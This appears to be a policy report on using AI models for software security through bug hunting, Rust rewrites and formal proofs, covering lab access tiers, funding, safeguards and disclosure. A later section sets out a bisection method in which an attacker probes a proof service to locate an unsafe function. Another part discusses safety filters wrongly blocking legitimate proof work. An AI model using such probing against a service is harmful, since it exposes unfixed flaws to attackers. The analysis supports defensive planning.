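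These positions mostly concern different software, so they conflict less than they seem to. Over the next six months, only bug hunting can do much for a browser or the Linux kernel. For a small library that reads untrusted files and rarely changes, it would be better to hunt for bugs now and rewrite the code or prove it correct soon afterward. Rewriting it in Rust makes more sense if the maintainers want to switch and have good tests. Proof is the better choice if the code has to stay in C, or if the main danger is a logic error in something with a clear specification, such as encryption.

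The hardest case is a large old program that changes every day and runs on devices nobody updates. None of the three approaches will help it much in the near term, so its owners may gain more security by isolating it or replacing the devices.

### Where the approaches help each other and where they compete

Work on one approach often helps another. Proof attempts and the giflib port both exposed bugs in existing code, and a specification written for a proof helps bug hunters find logic bugs. Tolmach and Klaus add that developers can use a formal model for fuzzing and for testing later versions, even if nobody finishes the proof. Bhargavan points out that a finished proof lets testers and reviewers concentrate on the code it doesn't cover.

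Rewriting code in Rust can also make it easier to prove correct later. In C, two pointers may refer to the same memory, so anyone proving something about one variable has to check whether changing another could affect it. Safe Rust's ownership rules exclude most of these cases. According to the Lean project, Microsoft is rewriting its cryptographic library SymCrypt in Rust and proving the new code correct in Lean. A company that expects to want a proof in a few years may have a second reason to choose Rust now.

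The order matters, though, because patches to C code lose most of their value if a Rust version replaces it the next month, and a proof about that code would lose nearly all its value. A team that has decided to replace a library soon should fix only the serious known flaws and spend the rest of its effort on the port.

Everyone also draws on the same budgets for AI computing, and the costs of open-source security fall on people who get little of the benefit. If the developers of the 16,000 packages that depend on OpenSSL contributed $14 per package, they could buy Theorem's proof. But each package would be protected whether or not its developers paid, so they have little reason to contribute. A large company or a government could pay the full cost.

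Skilled people are harder to get. In the libcurl example, hunting for bugs takes about 560 hours of engineers' time if the $3,000 per patch is all labor, while reviewing the Rust version takes about 1,370 hours. The proof takes about 640 hours for the patches, plus the time needed to check the statement being proved. For Signal, checking the statement means reading about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which takes 130 hours. Few people have the training to do this well.

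Outsiders can do some of this work, such as the security firms that check Claude's findings for Anthropic, or Rust engineers hired to review a port. But the maintainers must still decide whether to accept each change. If libcurl's 15 patches take 320 hours and one volunteer has ten hours a week for security, the work will take 32 weeks, slightly longer than the head start Epoch measured.

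## How should AI labs deploy these capabilities?

AI labs influence which of the three approaches defenders use, because they decide who gets their strongest models, for what work and at what price. Most of the programs they had announced by late 2026 focus on finding and patching flaws. The labs also restrict bug hunting more tightly than ordinary coding, although the same models do both.

### Who can use the strongest models

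Anthropic offers one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that Fable is generally available, while only approved users get Mythos, whose safeguards leave room for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Mythos was at first limited mainly to the partners in Project Glasswing. Other defenders can now apply through the scheme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October:

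| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Default user limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | None |
| Red Team | Authorized test attacks, including writing exploits | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 |

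Open-source maintainers can apply for the Defense tier as individuals if they have a paid plan and government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Anthropic has also extended Mythos 5.2 to approved government security teams through Amazon's cloud service for US agencies (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

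OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the program grew to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, who could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the company's model that refuses fewer legitimate security requests. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI later made its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, even more permissive, also only for vetted companies and researchers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* combines such models with Codex Security, a tool that investigates flaws, produces fixes and checks them.

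Google has published its proofs about Signal. Its researchers also review patches from its patching agent, CodeMender, before sending them to open-source projects. Theorem offers to verify open-source projects for free, but it can't take on many. VentureBeat reported that Theorem had four employees when it announced $6 million in funding. At the price Theorem estimates for OpenSSL, that sum would pay for only 27 proofs.

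### What the money pays for

| Program | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in credits | Scanning and securing partners' own software and open-source software |
| Anthropic's donations | $4 million in cash | Open-source security organizations |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in credits | Patching, automating scans and patches, and protecting projects from whole classes of attack |
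| OpenAI's program for essential services | $1 billion | Subsidized access to models and products, training, technical support and partnerships |

The Glasswing figures come from Anthropic's announcement of the project, and the $35 million comes from its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The $1 billion comes from OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. OpenAI elsewhere calls this sum credits, so it is unclear how much is cash.

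Neither company reports how much of its total goes to finding bugs, rewriting code or writing proofs. The clearest source of money for rewrites and proofs is the part of the Defender Advantage Fund that pays for protection against whole classes of attack. If that part gets a third of the fund, it has about $11.7 million, or 1% of all the money in the table, which would pay for about 53 proofs at Theorem's price for OpenSSL. Recipients of the other credits may also spend some of them on proofs, so the true share could be higher.

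The form of the funding also matters, because credits pay for a model's work but not for the people who review it. In the earlier libcurl example, credits could cover about 22% of the cost of a bug hunt but only 3% of a Rust rewrite, because nearly all of that cost is human review. They could cover up to 71% of a proof, if Theorem's price is entirely for computing. A lab that gives away only credits could therefore make proofs much cheaper but would hardly change the price of a careful rewrite.

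Money for patching is also scarce. Some of the organizations with early access to Mythos found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. At Bradley and Sastry's $3,000 per fix, patching them all would cost $387 million. Large companies can pay for their share, but volunteers can't. Anthropic's $4 million in donations would cover only about 1,300 fixes.

### Can labs separate defensive skills from offensive ones?

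An attacker gains almost nothing from a finished proof that a parser never writes outside its buffer, or from a Rust library that users have already installed. The work that leads to them can reveal more. Google's Rust port of giflib exposed an out-of-bounds write in the C version, which other people were still using. DeepMind proved that Signal code was insecure after old bugs were put back in, and proofs like that would be as useful to an attacker as a bug report.

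Defensive skill is much harder to separate from offensive skill. OpenAI acknowledges that defensive and offensive work often have the same basis, and Anthropic acknowledges this for patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. To prove that a function is safe, a model has to work out which inputs could make it fail. To translate a C function into Rust, the model has to work out the memory lifetimes that C programmers sometimes get wrong.

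The Chinese lab Moonshot tried to separate the skills during training by removing material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model kept 83% of the improvement it would otherwise have made (48 of 57.5 percentage points).

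This result comes from one model and one test, and some attack material may have stayed in the training data. But it suggests that most of the improvement came from general skill at programming and reasoning, which a lab can't remove without making the model worse at defense too. Moonshot had few other options because it publishes its model's weights, and anyone who downloads them can remove a filter or train the model on attack material again.

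Training a model to write proofs seems likely to make it better at finding bugs too, but direct evidence is lacking. The closest evidence is Anthropic's test on old logic bugs, in which informal proofs helped an existing model find bugs. The test doesn't show that training on proofs would help, and ordinary code review did about as well.

A lab could test whether training on proofs makes a model better at finding bugs. It would train two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one on extra proofs and the other on extra ordinary code, and test both on flaws discovered after their training data ends. If the copy trained on proofs found many more, the lab would have to restrict a specialized proof model about as tightly as a bug-finding model. If the difference was small, it could release a proof model much more freely. The experiment would cost little compared with training a frontier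 model.

### Do safeguards block proof work?

Safeguards sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic says that building safeguards that are both strong and precise is a major challenge, and it warns approved users that the model may still refuse work their tier allows. None of the labs appears to have published a false-block rate specifically for proofs or translations.

Most proof work does seem to get past Anthropic's blocks. Anthropic doesn't require approval for reviewing code, patching known issues or triaging security alerts, and writing a proof is closer to those tasks than to building an exploit. Andrews and Zhang used Opus 5.5, not Mythos, for their work on CPython, even though that work uncovered memory errors, and Kan and colleagues used the older Opus 4.7. But these researchers may have had approved access with fewer blocks, and people whose attempts failed are less likely to publish.

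Proofs about compiled programs carry more risk because they require a model to read machine code closely, as attackers do when they look for flaws in software whose source code they don't have. OpenAI offers this skill, binary reverse engineering, as an added feature of its restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber. Yet Leip favors working at this level, partly because one method can cover programs written in many languages.

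Even a filter that rarely blocks legitimate requests can disrupt a long proof. If it wrongly blocks one request in 1,000, an agent that makes 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of being blocked at least once. The agent can often try another route, but it may give up on the step where the code is unsafe. Labs could measure how often their filters interrupt proofs by running them on published proof projects, such as the port of CompCert to Lean, and counting the blocks. They should also test the filters on proofs about flawed programs, since those look most like bug hunting.

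### Restrict bug hunting but open up proof and translation

One policy would be to keep the strongest bug hunting for vetted users and let everyone use the same models for writing proofs and translating code into memory-safe languages. Anthropic's reasoning for its security products supports this. It considers direct access to a model the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can try to steer the model, and it considers the risk much lower if users receive only a specific result, such as a patch. Customers of its scanning tool, Claude Security, can already scan code they own with Mythos 5 and get a list of findings with suggested fixes, but they can't prompt Mythos directly.

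Companies can already apply to build defensive products in which customers neither direct the model nor see its raw output. A proof service could work the same way, with users submitting a library and receiving a proof or a Rust version. Such a service would also reduce the effect of Anthropic's pause, which delays new models for people who want to write proofs as well as for people who want to break into systems.

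A proof service can reveal where code is flawed even if it only answers "proved" or "not proved". Suppose one of a library's 1,024 functions is unsafe. An attacker could submit half of them, see whether the proof succeeds, and keep halving the group that contains the unsafe function. After ten requests, only that function would be left. In practice, many proofs fail because the model isn't good enough, so a failed proof would be weaker evidence of a flaw, but it would still help an attacker choose where to look.

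A lab could check who is asking, because the details of a failed proof can reveal a bug. Anyone can download open-source code, so the service should confirm that the user can approve changes to the project. When a proof fails, it should send the details only to the maintainers. Other users could still get finished proofs, as well as translations of code they wrote themselves.

Restricting bug hunting burdens defenders but doesn't stop attackers with open models or stolen access, who don't apply for approval. An unpaid maintainer may not want to hand over an ID and pay a subscription to protect software that others use for free. The supporters OpenAI has named for its access program are banks, investment firms and technology companies, which can easily handle the paperwork. But the Defense tier's two-day target is short, and opening the strongest bug-hunting models to everyone would help attackers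 immediately. It makes more sense to keep the vetting and remove the fee for maintainers.

### Pay for repairs, and ask first

Labs could give computing grants only to projects whose maintainers have agreed to take part. The maintainers would choose between a bug hunt, a port and a proof, and say how many reports they can handle each month. Some maintainers have already asked Anthropic to slow down. Requiring consent would also encourage labs to finish work on one project before starting the next. VulnCheck calculates that the 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's ledger were spread over 113 projects, an average of fewer than two each. Most of those projects probably still have flaws.

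Requiring maintainers' consent could leave the most neglected libraries exposed, because they may have nobody to give it and attackers won't wait. A lab could set a deadline of a few weeks. If no maintainer replies by then, it could send a serious flaw and its fix to the organizations that package the library for Linux users, since many of them can patch their own copies. It shouldn't treat silence as permission to replace the whole library, because nobody would maintain the new one.

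Labs could also deliver a patch with every report. Maintainers might reasonably object, since Mierczuk and colleagues found that frontier models' patches for complex flaws often failed. Whether such patches save time overall depends on how often they are right. Say that writing a patch takes a maintainer 21 hours, which is what $3,000 buys at $140 an hour, and that reviewing one takes four. If half of the AI patches are good, and the maintainer rewrites the others, the average is:

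4 + 0.5 × 21 = 14.5 hours

That saves about a third of the work. The patches would save time as long as more than 19% of them were good and the reviewer recognized the bad ones. If reviewers miss one bad patch in ten, 5% of all reports will end with a faulty fix. Claude Security requires a person to approve every patch, but a tired volunteer could approve one without understanding it. The lab should therefore pay someone who knows the code to check each patch before the maintainer sees it. It should also include a test with each patch that fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

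For a small component with many flaws, the lab could offer a proof or a Rust replacement instead of a patch for each flaw. That would spare the maintainers dozens of separate reviews, but only if they want the replacement.

### What to keep private and what to publish

When a proof attempt uncovers a flaw, labs should keep the failed steps, the model's notes and any patches private until the maintainers have released a fix, as with any other vulnerability report. Many proof projects work in public, and an unfinished proof that stops at one function may point attackers to the problem. Anthropic already withholds details of the flaws that Mythos found until users have widely installed the patches. OpenNET reports that the libexpat overflow Claude found during its proof work now has a public CVE number.

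Keeping a flaw secret while maintainers prepare a fix could still prevent many attacks, though secrecy protects users less now that others may soon find the same flaw. Secrecy also makes a lab's results hard to check, but the lab can meanwhile publish how many flaws it has reported, how many turned out to be real and how long the fixes took, without identifying any unfixed flaws.

There is a strong case for publishing the whole proof once the fixes are out. Thousands of packages depend on OpenSSL, and they could all rely on one proof of it. The supporting work, such as the processor model, may be even more valuable. Zellic and V12, for example, are sharing their research on x86 and aim to make their workflow reusable. If every company kept its processor model private, each would have to repeat that work and would make its own mistakes.

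Publishing proofs also has drawbacks. Attackers can see which code a proof leaves out and concentrate on that. They can also train their models on the proofs, which would matter if proof training turns out to improve bug hunting. Neither seems a good enough reason to keep proofs secret. Attackers can already read the code of open-source software, and users need to know a proof's limits to decide how far to trust it.

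Nobody will read 180 million lines of proof, so labs should put the few statements that matter in a short separate file, along with the assumptions, the exact version of the program and instructions for rechecking the proof.

### Who looks after the new code?

An AI-written replacement needs someone to maintain it after a lab has paid for the port. At the earlier estimate of $140,000 a year, keeping the translated version of curl up to date for five years would cost $700,000, about 3.5 times the price of translating and reviewing libcurl. But for a library that changes 11 times a month, instead of 11 times a day like curl, upkeep would cost only about $4,600 a year.

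The original developers are usually the best owners of a rewrite, because they can retire the old version instead of maintaining both. Microsoft's rewrite of its cryptographic library SymCrypt is an encouraging example. Lean reports that the company's engineers write ordinary Rust, without limiting themselves to features that are easy to verify, and keep adding optimizations for particular processors. The proofs adapt to these changes. SymCrypt's Son Ho says the team verifies code faster than it can write it. However, Microsoft employs verification experts, and most open-source projects have none.

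If the developers don't want the new version, somebody else has to commit to maintaining it for years, such as a foundation or a large company that depends on the library. Without that commitment, a lab would do better to spend the money on patches or on a proof about the existing code.

Theorem has tried a different arrangement with one customer, whose old software kept crashing. VentureBeat reports that Theorem's system wrote 16,000 lines of new code from a specification of a few hundred lines and checked that the two matched. The customer deployed the code without reviewing it by hand. In future, the customer may only have to maintain the specification and have AI rewrite the code when something changes. That would be far less work, but any mistake or gap in the specification would carry over into the product.

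Projects could also become dependent on a lab. People can't repair a 600,000-line proof by hand, so a project that has one needs a capable model whenever its code changes. If the lab raises its prices or withdraws access, the project may have to choose between freezing its code and giving up the proof. Grants for proofs should therefore cover several years of repairs, and the tools should work with models from more than one company.

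### What CISA and DARPA ask for and fund

The US government supports all three approaches, but mostly through separate programs. In *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI advise software manufacturers against using memory-unsafe languages for new critical-infrastructure products when a good alternative exists. They also asked manufacturers with existing products written in those languages to publish a plan by January 1, 2026 for dealing with memory-safety flaws, starting with the most exposed code. The guidance is voluntary, but labs can use any published plans to find manufacturers to help and see which code they want to fix first.

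DARPA awarded $8.5 million to the top three teams in the AI Cyber Challenge final. With the health research agency ARPA-H, it offered all the finalists a further $1.4 million for getting their tools into real critical software. DARPA's TRACTOR program funds translation from C to Rust, and its PROVERS program funds tools that let ordinary engineers write proofs and repair them when the code changes. The labs' own programs have no obvious equivalent to PROVERS, though their models could probably do much of the work of writing and repairing proofs.

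Governments also influence who gets access. Anthropic reviews applications for its Specialized tier together with the US government, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testers in the US and UK. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for getting advanced AI to defenders before strong attack capabilities become widely available. That argument favors quick work such as scanning and patching. Agencies that buy equipment they will use for 20 years have more reason to want memory-safe or proven code, and could require it in their contracts.

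Jason Gross, Theorem's co-founder, goes further, telling VentureBeat that proofs are now cheap enough that failing to use them for critical systems might count as gross negligence. But Theorem sells verification, and nobody has yet shown that its methods work on most critical systems. A legal requirement to have "a proof" would also be easy to satisfy with a weak specification, so the rule would have to name the property to be proven, such as the absence of memory errors, and require the proof to cover the version of the software that customers run.
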